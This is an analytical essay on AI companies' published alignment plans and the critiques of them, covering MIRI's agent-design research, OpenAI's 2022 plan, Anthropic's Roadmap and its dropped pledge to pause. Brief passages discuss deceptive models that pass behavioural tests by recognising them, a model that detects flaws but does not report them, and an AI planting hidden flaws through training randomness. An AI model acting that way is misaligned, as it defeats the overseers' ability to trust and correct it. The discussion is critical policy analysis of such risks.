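Soares called the reconstruction "a decent summary" but changed two parts of it. He expected some early design choices to make a system very hard to align later, but he did not expect most small mistakes to cause a catastrophe. He compared those choices to a decision about how the C programming language stores text, which was still causing security flaws decades later. He also gave less weight to unforeseen problems than Dewey had, because MIRI chose its research with many predictable kinds of failure in mind. This surprised Dewey, who had understood that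 thinking about particular failures was the wrong way to approach HRAD. A year after the review, Dewey and Soares were still correcting basic points in each other's accounts.

Other readers questioned the comparison with rival approaches. One argued that Christiano's ideas about learning from people looked better than MIRI's only because fewer critics had examined them. Christiano agreed that his ideas had been discussed less, but replied that they were concrete, which made them easier to criticise, and that MIRI would face several of the same difficulties.

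### Three versions, then four

Three years later Issa Rice tried to work out what the two sides disagreed about. Posting as riceissa (2020), in *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux*, Rice collected statements by MIRI's staff and critics and found three possible arguments for making HRAD the top priority. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, turned the post into a paper and added a more modest argument, which comes first here:

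- **Incidental utility:** the research improves people's understanding of some subjects relevant to safety, whether or not it is more important than other research.
- **Deconfusion:** people have no hope of aligning advanced AI while they are so confused about reasoning and agency. Becoming less confused would help even if no exact theory resulted.
- **Precise specification:** researchers can find a theory exact enough to build an aligned agent from the ground up.
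- **Prediction:** researchers can find a theory exact enough to predict roughly how any agent will behave, including one built from an opaque neural network.

The argument from precise specification requires that people can understand and predict how at least one advanced AI system will act, while the argument from prediction requires this for every advanced system. If neural networks stay too opaque for any theory to explain, the argument from prediction fails. The argument from precise specification could survive if developers were willing to build a different kind of system.

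A critic therefore has to know which argument MIRI was making. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had argued from prediction, although they thought some critics, including Dewey, seemed to attribute that argument to MIRI. Rohin Shah, who later led Google DeepMind's 2025 paper, objected mainly to deconfusion and precise specification. He expected MIRI's theories to remain imprecise, and doubted that an imprecise theory could still be useful once people had applied it first to machine learning and then to AGI.

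In a comment on Rice's post, Rob Bensinger of MIRI said that deconfusion and precise specification sounded approximately right. But he had not checked this with MIRI's researchers, who had different ideas about how people were most likely to achieve aligned AGI. Richard Ngo, a critic of the work, commented that his objections had more than once missed what its supporters cared about. He thought critics had no clearly stated position to answer, so they had to work one out themselves before arguing against it.

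### The grant of 2017

Later in 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year. This was close to the sum it had rejected in 2016, and the grant came sooner than the funder had expected. Open Philanthropy planned to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

The main change was a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety and an outstanding reputation in the field. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone comparable who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. It had also made more grants for AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a strong endorsement of MIRI's approach.

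The funder was still unconvinced by MIRI's argument and, on balance, its advisors' opinions left it sceptical about the value of the research. It had become more confident only that the work had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", partly because it was so unlike other safety research. One critic of MIRI had bet $1,000 at even odds that the funder's evaluation would not become more favourable. He lost, and the winner had the money sent to MIRI.

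### Was the case unwritten, or were the reviewers unqualified?

Some evidence suggests that the reviewers lacked the background to judge the technical results. Open Philanthropy struggled to find anyone qualified to assess Fallenstein and Kumar's paper. An advisor who was unimpressed by "Inductive Coherence" thought it "very possible" that they had misunderstood it. A professor asked why another paper had ignored a simple standard algorithm, and Soares pointed out that one of the paper's examples was meant to show that the algorithm fails. The enthusiastic review in 2017 also suggests that the choice of reader mattered. One commenter on Dewey's post noted that all four advisors had worked in machine learning or favoured methods based on it, which might have given them a shared blind spot.

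This is a weaker explanation for the doubts about relevance, which did more to limit the grant. Christiano had started out pursuing MIRI's approach himself, and Dewey had previously worked with MIRI and done alignment research elsewhere. Soares was surprised by how much he and Dewey disagreed. If someone with that experience can't reconstruct MIRI's argument after 100 hours and many conversations, MIRI has probably not written enough of it down. The papers were little help to reviewers, since one barely alluded to safety and another did not mention it. MIRI admitted in 2016 that it had not yet written up its thinking on many of these questions.

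Unwritten knowledge therefore better explains the failure to understand why MIRI thought its agenda mattered. But a fuller document might not have changed the funder's mind. The critic who lost the bet thought the simplest explanation was that MIRI was working on the wrong problems or not doing much good research. Soares's two beliefs could also have been wrong even if they were clear.

By 2024 MIRI had moved away from this research because it had grown "increasingly pessimistic" about getting significant results in time, according to *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024). In 2016 the advisors had been most confident that the work would not help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years, so MIRI came to share much of their doubt about timing. This leaves open whether the theory would have helped if researchers had had more time to develop it.

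## Could critics hold the companies to their statements?

Critics could hold the companies to their written statements, but many of the best objections concerned what those statements left out. The fullest answers to objections against OpenAI's 2022 plan appeared on the personal blog of one of the plan's authors, so critics had to decide who could speak for OpenAI before they could say what its position was.

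### The challenge of December 2022

Just over three months after OpenAI published its alignment plan, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI challenged Anthropic and DeepMind each to come up with a plan, write it down and publicly announce it as the organisation's current alignment plan. Their colleague Rob Bensinger wrote up the challenge as *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers* (2022).

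Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a plan much more concrete than a company's confidence that it would be conscientious once it had an AGI. The plan could have branches for questions the company expected to settle later, and it could be vague where full detail might show other developers how to build more capable AI, or put readers off a strange but good idea that was hard to explain in public.

They didn't expect events to follow anybody's plan. They thought writing a plan makes people state their crucial assumptions in one place, where they can spot contradictions and notice when new information should change something. They also hoped organisations would compete to have the most reasonable plan.

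Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with OpenAI's approach, which they considered a variant of "use relatively unaligned AI to align AI", but they strongly supported its decision to publish. Yudkowsky had the impression that Anthropic and DeepMind had no plan, secret or otherwise. Soares guessed that individual researchers had plans or partial plans that their organisations had not agreed on. Neither had checked this with the companies.

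DeepMind's alignment team posted its slides on 7 March 2023, and Anthropic published its core views the next day, but the timing doesn't show that the challenge prompted either publication. DeepMind had not formally endorsed the slides, so only Anthropic had published a text as an organisation, as Yudkowsky and Soares had asked.

One reader asked what MIRI's own plan was. A MIRI staff member answered that it had no organisational plan for solving alignment at the time, but was funding any idea with "even a tiny scrap of hope". The staff member thought a plan was crucial for organisations trying to build AGI, which MIRI was not doing.

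Jan Leike, first author of OpenAI's post, thanked its critics and asked for more criticism. He pointed them to a longer defence on his blog. He did not expect it to persuade most of them, but thought it would give them more to criticise.

### Would AI assistants speed up the wrong research?

OpenAI wanted to build a system that could make "faster and better alignment research progress than humans can". Critics objected that such a system would probably speed up other AI research too. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that developers will almost certainly fail to make an assistant that is useful only for alignment. If an unaligned AGI is much easier to build than an aligned one, the assistant may help people build the unaligned one first.

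Suppose that, at today's pace, alignment needs ten more years of research and dangerous AI is eight years away. If AI assistants double the speed of both, alignment takes five years and dangerous AI takes four, so alignment still comes too late. If they triple the speed of alignment research and only double the speed of other AI research, alignment takes a little over three years and arrives in time.

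One reader of the MIRI challenge claimed that OpenAI must be assuming that its assistants would help only with alignment, that it could reserve them for alignment, or that there would be enough time anyway. Another reader replied that assistants might be enough if they shifted the balance between alignment and capabilities research. The first reader agreed that the claim was wrong as written. The revised claim depended on how much assistants would speed up each kind of research and how well OpenAI could keep them away from people working on capabilities.

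Critics could make this objection from the official text alone, because OpenAI had left the risk out of its list of limitations. But to find out what Leike thought about the risk, they had to read his blog, where he had written in March 2022, five months before the official post, that a system built to help with alignment might be very similar to one that sped up AI progress more than alignment.

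He gave his main reply that December in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He conceded that most of his team's daily work was ordinary machine learning research, so automating it would mean building a general machine learning researcher. But he thought other people would build one as soon as they could, whatever OpenAI's alignment team did. He also argued that once research was largely automated, a company could move computing power from capabilities to alignment whenever its alignment methods were inadequate. He thought it was much easier to ask for more resources than to ask colleagues to stop work they were excited about.

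Leike also mentioned, but gave little weight to, a historical argument that faster research matters less if computing power mostly drives progress. The computing power used in AI had been doubling about every 3.4 months, while efficiency, which research improves, had doubled only every 16 months. At those rates, computing power grows more than elevenfold in a year and efficiency by about 70 per cent. Leike doubted that the trend would continue and thought someone might discover a much better design for AI models.

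In *Why I'm optimistic about OpenAI's alignment approach*, a forum thread about the post, one reader asked why a safety team should work on automation if others were going to do it anyway, when it could wait for them and spend the time on interpretability. Leike's prediction that others would automate AI research now looks right, since Amodei reported in 2026 that AI was speeding up such research across the industry. His expectation about resources looks less accurate, because OpenAI's managers reportedly turned down his team's requests for extra computing power.

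The EA Forum critic thought a company might be able to use powerful research tools safely if it had excellent security and was very well run, but added, "If that is explicitly the plan, I'd like that to be stated." Otherwise, the critic thought, commercial incentives would probably lead the company to use the tools to speed up everything. OpenAI's post has no rule about who may use the assistants for what, so a critic could not accuse the company of breaking one.

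### Was the plan specific enough to test?

OpenAI wrote that it would push existing alignment ideas as far as possible and document "precisely how they can succeed or why they will fail". One reader who took up MIRI's challenge called this "not a plan at all" but a "meta-plan". As this reader understood it, OpenAI did not know how to solve alignment, so it would build an AI to make people smarter and then try again.

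The reader wanted OpenAI to state its assumptions, publish predictions that could turn out to be wrong, and set up a way to check them and change course. OpenAI had called interpretability important, for example, but no step in its plan depended on it. The reader compared this to a mathematical proof that never uses one of the theorem's assumptions, which usually means something is missing.

Other critics doubted that any test of behaviour would be informative. Suppose developers think a model is equally likely to be aligned or deceptive. If an aligned model would pass their tests 99 per cent of the time, and so would a deceptive model that recognised the tests, a pass leaves the odds even. One critic expected this to happen once models were intelligent enough, because a model that could detect that its developers were selecting for good behaviour would behave well whatever its goals.

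Leike's partial answer was that developers could catch a model pursuing the wrong goal and retrain it, as long as they could reliably score its behaviour in new situations. This assumes that behaviour reveals the goal, which is the point in dispute.

Leike also proposed measuring the gap between how well a model recognises flawed answers and how well it points out the flaws in writing. If a model recognises 80 of 100 flawed answers but its comments expose only 50, it can probably detect problems that it does not report. When his team measured the gap, it was surprisingly small, which Leike found encouraging, but it did not shrink as models got larger, which worried him. The measurement was close to what the critics had asked for, because a growing gap would have counted against the plan.

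The plan relied most heavily on OpenAI's belief that "evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it". OpenAI stated this in its official post without defending it, and Leike gave the evidence on his blog. In one example, he estimated that a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review. Yet separate committees agreed 77 per cent of the time on whether to accept a paper, and 94 per cent of the time on accepting the most highly rated ones.

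The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5 per cent of them. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees were right, particularly about work whose author was trying to fool them. Leike acknowledged this weakness. A malicious AI system could plant a hidden flaw in a model just by manipulating the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it. The EA Forum critic added that alignment researchers often disagree about which past research was valuable, even after years to evaluate it.

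When a reader asked about philosophical problems in alignment, Leike said he was less optimistic about them, because philosophy is often much harder to evaluate and may be no easier to evaluate than to produce. The reader then asked how likely it was that the approach would seem to work while people accepted persuasive but wrong arguments, and what OpenAI would do if AI proved bad at philosophy. Another reader asked what evidence would show that a new system was aligned enough to use. Neither the blog post nor the official post includes a backup plan or a standard for how aligned a system must be before it is used.

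Another critic in the thread asked how much help OpenAI was counting on. A tool that made researchers 20 per cent more productive would be useful, as Google Docs is, but it would not amount to a plan for alignment. Leike suggested asking what kind of reasoning an AI system would need in order to do 95 or 99 per cent of the work. These figures made his ambition much clearer than OpenAI's phrase "almost all of the cognitive labor" had.

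### Who may speak for a company?

One respondent to the challenge first asked who at OpenAI had endorsed the plan. Without inside knowledge, the respondent assumed that only the alignment team had, and that the team could not influence the people working on capabilities. If so, a critic could blame the team for a weak plan but not for failing to slow the company down.

Leike's blog is good evidence of what the 2022 post meant. He later wrote on his home page that he had developed OpenAI's approach. But by then he was leading a team at Anthropic, and a competitor's employee can't bind OpenAI through his blog. Even while he was at OpenAI, a promise on his own blog would have been a personal one. Another OpenAI employee who discussed the plan with critics on LessWrong was careful to say that they could not speak for the company.

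Readers had less information about Anthropic's strategy. Before the company published its core views, someone considering a job there wrote *My understanding of Anthropic strategy* after talking to people inside and outside the company. According to the post, Anthropic aimed to be one of the "top players", competitive with OpenAI and DeepMind, and its leaders believed that nobody could solve alignment independently of developing AGI. The writer presented the post as observations, mostly from people who supported the strategy, and left personal criticism for a sequel. Some readers were still unsure what the strategy was. One commented that a strategy is a kind of prediction, so it should rule out some things a company might do.

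Other people soon used the post as evidence. In *Call to demand answers from Anthropic about joining the AI*, a discussion on the EA Forum, someone asked why another user believed that Anthropic had joined an arms race. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, referred them to the post. This reconstruction was probably the best source available at the time, but a critic who quoted "top players" from it as Anthropic's stated aim would have been quoting a job applicant's notes.

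Some texts are harder to classify. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* is a public version of a document that an Anthropic employee wrote for colleagues. The employee described most current language models as "pretty well aligned" and thanked Kaplan, Leike and many others for discussion and comments. Senior staff had evidently seen the argument, but they may not have agreed with it.

The following order of authority would settle most of these cases, starting with the most authoritative source:

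1. A statement or policy that the company issued in its own name.
2. A signed essay by one of its leaders on the company's website, where it describes what the company does or intends to do.
3. A personal post by an employee who wrote the strategy or helps carry it out.
4. A remark by an employee in a comment or conversation.
5. An outsider's reconstruction.

A source lower on the list can show that a higher one is out of date, but it can't add a promise to it. Pachocki's 2026 essay can show that OpenAI no longer relies on the methods of 2022, even though the 2022 post is more official. Leike's blog can explain what OpenAI meant by evaluating research, but it can't commit the company to measuring the gap he described. Evidence about a company's conduct doesn't belong on the list, because it shows whether the company kept to its position, not what the position was.

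### Did Anthropic promise not to advance the frontier?

Sources conflict over whether Anthropic promised not to advance the frontier, meaning not to release models more capable than anything already available. Several people believed it had after talking with its leaders or staff, including one who discussed the company's scaling policy with Amodei in October 2022. In *Anthropic's core views on AI safety*, a LessWrong discussion of the official text, a reader reported an employee saying that Anthropic wanted to stay near the front so that its research would be relevant, but not at the very front, where it would accelerate the race.

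When the subject came up again years later, someone at Anthropic reportedly said that this might once have been the company's priority in practice, but had not been an explicit policy or commitment.

The core views rank highest here, but they don't contain the promise. Anthropic aimed only to be "thoughtful" about demonstrating frontier capabilities. It came closest to a rule when it described holding Claude back in 2022 and releasing it once the gap between Claude and "the public state of the art" was "smaller".

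The LessWrong reader noticed that the paragraph explaining Anthropic's restraint also suggested that Claude was still slightly ahead of the models the public could use, though by a smaller gap. If so, releasing Claude advanced the public frontier. The wording is ambiguous, and the reader wasn't sure of this interpretation. But a company that had promised never to advance the frontier would be unlikely to describe a release this way.

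The employee's remark comes fourth in the order, so critics can't use it to read "thoughtful" as a ban. They can fairly write that Anthropic professed restraint in 2023 and later promoted models as setting a new bar, but not that it broke a promise in its core views. This conclusion covers only the company's public statements. If its leaders privately gave investors or recruits a firmer assurance, those people would have a legitimate complaint whatever the web page contains.

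### What the later statements left out

Andy Matuschak, a software designer and researcher, found Anthropic's core views "awfully unpersuasive" on AI risk. In notes published as *Anthropic* (2023), he objected that the company had not discussed anyone's incentives. He argued that its founders, funders and employees, and the organisation itself, would all face enormous pressure to accelerate. If Anthropic expected to resist that pressure, he wrote, it needed to explain how.

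He also asked how Anthropic's work would affect other companies, whether they would take any notice of its safety research, and why the public should not call for a complete halt to its work. He thought Anthropic's account of the risks left out people who deliberately misuse AI, and he doubted that interpretability would advance fast enough to help.

Matuschak was a little too harsh about misuse, because Anthropic had mentioned it as part of its research on societal impacts. He was right about incentives. Anthropic had warned that competition could push companies into using systems they had no reason to trust, but it did not apply the warning to itself. It later partly answered this criticism elsewhere, with a plan to give majority control of its board to a trust with no financial stake in the company.

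Matuschak also quoted Habryka, who thought the plan came down to "we are the good guys" and therefore depended on trusting Anthropic's leaders. Critics can't resolve an objection like this by checking Anthropic's wording, because the company made no claim about its own incentives that could turn out to be false. That is a weakness in a document meant to explain why Anthropic should build frontier models.

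OpenAI gave Zvi Mowshowitz more material to assess in 2025, when it published a "snapshot" of how it thought about safety. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025), he called the snapshot a very good document given its assumptions and asked other labs to write similar ones. He then identified three assumptions that he rejected and noted which of them OpenAI had stated.

| Assumption | Stated or inferred? | Mowshowitz's objection |
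|---|---|---|
| AI progress will not involve abrupt changes | Stated | Several models already seem to have brought sudden changes, and safety methods may stop working just as failures become more dangerous |
| AI can remain a mere tool under human direction | Inferred | Competition will push people to give AI goals and remove human checks |
| Economic life will keep its basic form | Inferred | Property, basic rights and even access to necessities might not survive |

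Critics can most easily hold OpenAI to its stated assumption, because the company based its case for gradual release on it. Mowshowitz agreed with releasing models gradually for the time being, but argued that it makes sense only if a company also uses it "to figure out when to stop". He pointed out that OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 looked silly only in hindsight, since nobody had known in advance that the model would do no harm.

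OpenAI could deny the two assumptions that Mowshowitz inferred. He based the first, that AI will always be a tool, partly on an example in which a misaligned AI acts "on behalf of its user" and causes harm by accident. He thought a misaligned system might act against its user or have no real user. But OpenAI had also listed the undermining of human control as a danger, which is hard to reconcile with that assumption. The inference about economic life is even weaker. OpenAI predicted more change than the world has seen since the 1500s, and Mowshowitz had to argue that even this was compatible with ordinary property and trade.

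His argument about competition has held up. He thought that even if researchers solved alignment "in every useful sense", people would hand more and more authority to AI because it was locally effective. OpenAI's leaders moved towards a similar view in November 2026, when they wrote that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded more gently to Google DeepMind's paper. In *Import AI 407* (2025), he found "nothing too surprising" in it, since the company was combining several imperfect safeguards much as its competitors were. He compared this to stacking slices of Swiss cheese so that no hole goes all the way through. He praised Google DeepMind for being honest about misalignment, and was perplexed that the public paid so little attention. If Ford announced that it could not rule out its cars deciding to run people over, he wrote,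 customers would be alarmed, and even more so on learning that Chrysler had the same problem.

Clark's company used much the same approach, so he had little reason to attack it. His comparison is still a serious objection to the whole industry, because a car maker with such an unsolved problem would not be allowed to keep selling faster cars. Google DeepMind could reply that it had set governance aside as a separate subject and had called it at least as important as the technical work. Critics can object to that choice, but they can't accuse the company of concealing it.

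### The AI Safety Index

A panel convened by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, was much harsher. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts read a file of evidence on each company and graded it in each area, deciding for themselves how to weigh the indicators. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

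| Company | Overall | Existential safety | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | D+ | B- | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | D+ | C+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | D | C | C- | B- |

Of the six areas, existential safety comes closest to covering strategy statements alone. Every company did badly in it, and the six companies not in this table all got an F. The panel credited the companies with some constructive attempts, including OpenAI's call for governance institutions and Google DeepMind's commitments on monitoring, but judged them "entirely inadequate". It also questioned the industry's reliance on interpretability and on reading models' reasoning, because "detection is not prevention".

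That last objection applies to all three companies' strategies. The slogan is too simple, because a monitor that catches a dangerous action in time can prevent harm. But a company that detects misalignment still has to stop using the model or fix it. The institute complained that it was unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of its executives. It also wanted OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override its internal safety advisers.

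The companies could give their own account before the panel graded them. The institute drew mainly on public documents, research and news reports, and sent each company a survey to fill the gaps. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that five of the nine companies completed the survey. The other four were Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, so all three companies in the table completed it.

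The grades are a useful summary of informed opinion, but they aren't precise measurements. Without each panellist's grades, readers can't tell whether the panel agreed that Anthropic deserved 0.38 points more than OpenAI or whether one or two members produced the difference. The institute also wants the Index to put pressure on companies, and several panellists founded or lead organisations that work on AI risk or campaign for regulation. The panellists may still be right, but their criticisms deserve more attention than the letter grades.

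The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the grades predate the attack on Hugging Face, Pachocki's essay and Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators. Some grades in the previous edition were also poor. Kulp (2025) reported in *It's 'kind of jarring'* that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had earned some of the worst possible grades on existential safety.

In July the Future of Life Institute also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approached certain dangers. Some had made the pledge depend on what their competitors did. Reviewers called this "moving goalposts". The institute judged that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't reliably act on their stated commitments, and that their leaders' reassuring public messages didn't match how the companies behaved or what they told legislators.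 If that is right, even a current, official statement may not help a critic predict what a company will do.

### Changing the plan

The companies can reply that a research plan ought to change with the evidence. OpenAI wrote in 2022 that it expected to adapt its approach, and Leike gave the best reason to. Researchers make much faster progress once they have a system that just about works and a rough measure of whether each change improves it. They expect to replace the measure too, since any measure becomes misleading if people optimise for it long enough. A team that had committed itself to its first method couldn't use what it learned.

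The critics mostly accept that a company may change its plan, but they think it can also tell people when it does. Yudkowsky and Soares asked for plans with branches. Mowshowitz, who was deeply sceptical of OpenAI's next plan, singled out its "stated willingness to learn and modify the approach" for praise in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* (2023). The reader who called OpenAI's post a meta-plan asked the company to write down its assumptions and correct course when one of them failed.

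For example, when OpenAI concluded that existing techniques would not scale to superintelligence, it could have added a sentence saying so to its 2022 post. This would not have slowed any research or helped a competitor, because OpenAI published the same conclusion on another page. Yudkowsky and Soares had accepted that companies might withhold sensitive details, but a company can keep a new method secret and still disclose that the old one is no longer its main approach.

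Critics tend to overlook that a company can be accused of weakening a pledge only if it has published one. Anthropic keeps every version of its Responsible Scaling Policy online, which makes it easy for the institute to identify what it calls a "walk-back" on pausing and ask the company to reverse it. If critics treat every announced revision as a betrayal, companies will have a reason to publish less or to make changes quietly.

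Critics can reduce this problem by asking why the company made the change. If experiments show that a method doesn't work, the company should drop it, and critics should give it credit for saying so. A pledge to pause is different because it is meant to hold even when keeping it hurts the company's business. A company may weaken such a pledge because its competitors have not stopped, but that doesn't make its models any safer.

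## What do documents with a version history do differently?

A version history makes it much easier for outsiders to see what a company changed, when, and often why, but it doesn't stop the company from weakening a commitment. Anthropic is the best example of both, because it logged changes to its safety goals and its main safety policy throughout 2026. Under several laws and codes, companies are now expected to publish and justify changes to frontier safety frameworks, but none requires this for a general alignment strategy.

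### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

In February 2026 Anthropic began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a web page of dated goals for security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy. Anthropic called these goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and said it would openly grade its progress. It hoped public deadlines would push its departments to work together and that other developers would publish similar goals.

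Anthropic's page includes a numbered list of updates, with twelve recorded between 2 April and 19 October (Anthropic, 2026). A companion page, *Previous goals* (Anthropic, 2026), gives the full wording of each goal the company has completed or meaningfully changed, along with its target date and outcome.

| Kind of change | Date in 2026 | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 2 April | Chose and began two ambitious security research projects |
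| Completed | 2 April | Wrote an internal report on its rules for keeping customers' data |
| Completed | 8 July | Published policy proposals for governments |
| Completed | 19 October | Built prototypes for the two security projects |
| Completed | 19 October | Built an automated system that finds ways around its safeguards |
| Delayed | 5 May | Moved one security project's deadline from 15 May to 30 September |
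| Removed | 5 May | Decided not to set another goal on data retention |
| Removed | 19 October | Retired the alignment goal |
| Reworded | 10 July | Changed the deadline for publishing updates to Claude's constitution |
| Reworded | 29 July | Corrected a date from 15 to 30 September |
| Added | 19 October | Set security goals for data centres and computing platforms |
| Added | 19 October | Set two policy goals |

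Some of this sorting is debatable. For example, Anthropic counts the whole data retention goal as completed because it had promised only to write a report and then either set a new goal or announce that it would not set one.

Readers can use the archive to check a claim that a goal has been met against the original goal. Anthropic pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. Its original goal was to have an internal method at least as good as all of those people combined. In October it reported that its automated system had beaten the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. The comparisons covered eight questions and three generations of the filters that block help with biological weapons. This result fits the original goal well, but Anthropic designed the test, ran it and judged the result, and it was still planning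 to publish a fuller account.

Anthropic's claim about one of the security projects is weaker. The project was meant to learn how Anthropic's work would change under extreme security, with isolated networks and matching physical controls. In October, Anthropic wrote that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the goal, but had not focused on the physical controls. The archive shows that these controls had been in every version of the project since February, though someone reading only the log might take them for a side issue.

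Anthropic doesn't seem to have edited the log's earlier entries afterwards. The first four entries in the version of the Roadmap online in June (Anthropic, 2026) have the same wording as in November. The June version also contains the wrong date that Anthropic corrected in July. Few companies would announce such a small correction, and OpenAI removed a whole sentence from its 2022 post without a note.

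### The retired alignment goal

The entry most relevant to alignment strategy concerns the goal "Upholding Claude's Constitution", which Anthropic had meant to achieve by 1 October 2026. Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October and reported mixed results.

| Part of the goal | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|
| Keep the public constitution up to date | Done |
| Check a representative sample of training data and rewards against the constitution | Done at first, but no longer routine |
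| Assess models' alignment, partly with evidence from interpretability | Done |
| Thoroughly test its own arguments that its models are aligned | Done, "though not as extensively as we had intended" |

Anthropic stopped the routine checks of training data because they had found nothing that its existing reviews missed. A recent repeat also found nothing. This is good news if the checks would have caught a serious problem, but they covered only a sample, and Anthropic was looking only for glaring conflicts that Claude could detect. If one training example in 100,000 badly contradicted the constitution, a random sample of 10,000 would miss every such example about 90 per cent of the time. Anthropic could have made a better case for stopping by planting known faults in the data and reporting how many the checks caught.

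Anthropic also tested its own arguments less than planned, which is harder to excuse than dropping the data checks. When it set the goal in February, it wrote that its tests so far were too limited to count as thorough. It also had "high confidence" that it could achieve the parts of the goal that did not depend on interpretability. The Roadmap commits Anthropic to try not to make goals less ambitious just because it can't carry them out. Dropping the data checks is consistent with this, since Anthropic could have continued them but decided they weren't worth the effort. It gave no such reason for the reduced testing.

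Anthropic said it retired the whole goal because it wanted more time to think about which goals are most effective for alignment, and it promised to publish more about this. For now it has kept one part, a plan to publish changes to Claude's constitution within 90 days, which it had already loosened in July.

Anthropic originally had to publish "relevant internal updates" to its constitution within 90 days of making them. The 90 days now run from the day it deploys a model trained on the new text, inside or outside the company. If Anthropic revised the constitution on 1 March and deployed the first such model on 1 June, the deadline would move from 30 May to 30 August. If it never deployed a model trained on the revision, it would never have to publish the revision. Anthropic recorded this change as a clarification, and perhaps it had always meant the rule to work this way. But readers who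 compared the two versions in the archive could see that the deadline might now fall months later.

Alignment is now the only one of the Roadmap's four main areas without a dated goal. Anthropic does plan to monitor its internal AI development much more closely by January 2027, partly to make sure its models follow the constitution. Further down the page, it still lists "systematic alignment audits and other measures for upholding Claude's Constitution" among the goals it expects to accomplish by early 2027. The log is therefore more up to date than the rest of the page.

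Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the company's risk reports to discuss changes to the Roadmap and any goals it failed to meet. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, so the next is due by February 2027 and will give outsiders another chance to check what happened.

Outsiders can't check some parts of the Roadmap because Anthropic redacts the public version to protect its intellectual property and to avoid helping attackers. It gives the full text to all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to help oversee the company. They can see whether a redacted goal has changed or whether a completed goal had further conditions. The public has to trust them to object if the published version is misleading.

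### The promise to pause

Anthropic has kept a similar record of its Responsible Scaling Policy for longer. It published nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Under the policy, Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a change log. For several versions, Anthropic also provides a marked-up comparison with the previous text.

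Anthropic has used these records to admit failures. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of model tests three days after a three-month deadline. The new version of the policy extended the deadline to six months, because Anthropic thought three months had left its teams too little time for thorough testing. The change may have been sensible, but it also relaxed a rule that the company had just broken, which outsiders would not have known without the record.

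The largest change came with version 3.0, in February 2026. In the previous version, Anthropic had publicly promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless it had measures that kept the risks acceptable. Without those measures, it would have had to pause. Anthropic dropped this commitment and turned many of the stricter safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry.

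Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet. Anthropic also gave other reasons in its announcement. Tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the strongest security measures might be impossible without state help. Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

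Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for GovAI, at first reacted rather negatively. They thought Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A report in which the company admits to high risk and still justifies release won't show the world that it takes the danger seriously, the way a pause would have. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

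Williams and Freund became more positive about Anthropic dropping the promise after they considered the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and either fallen behind or used an exception in the policy to carry on anyway. Using the exception would have encouraged it to play down the risk of each new model. Williams and Freund would rather a company openly drop a promise than keep one it won't follow. Their argument is persuasive as a defence of honesty, but Anthropic had other options. They suggested that it could have promised minimum staffing for its Roadmap goals, or required the board to approve the release of very capable models.

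Mowshowitz was less forgiving in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He read the new version as containing "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about releasing models, because Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides whether the argument is good. He exaggerated a little, since Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing protections against models helping with chemical and biological weapons. It also promises to delay development if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if they all have strong safety measures and it does not. But these conditions will be hard for outsiders to verify, and much of the new system depends on Anthropic's own reporting, as Williams and Freund also complained.

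The change log was a poor guide to this revision. In it, Anthropic described version 3.0 as "a comprehensive rewrite" and linked to its announcement for details. There, Anthropic explained the new structure at length but never said plainly that it had dropped a promise to pause. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, called the move away from implied promises to pause the biggest change in a post of his own, as GovAI noted.

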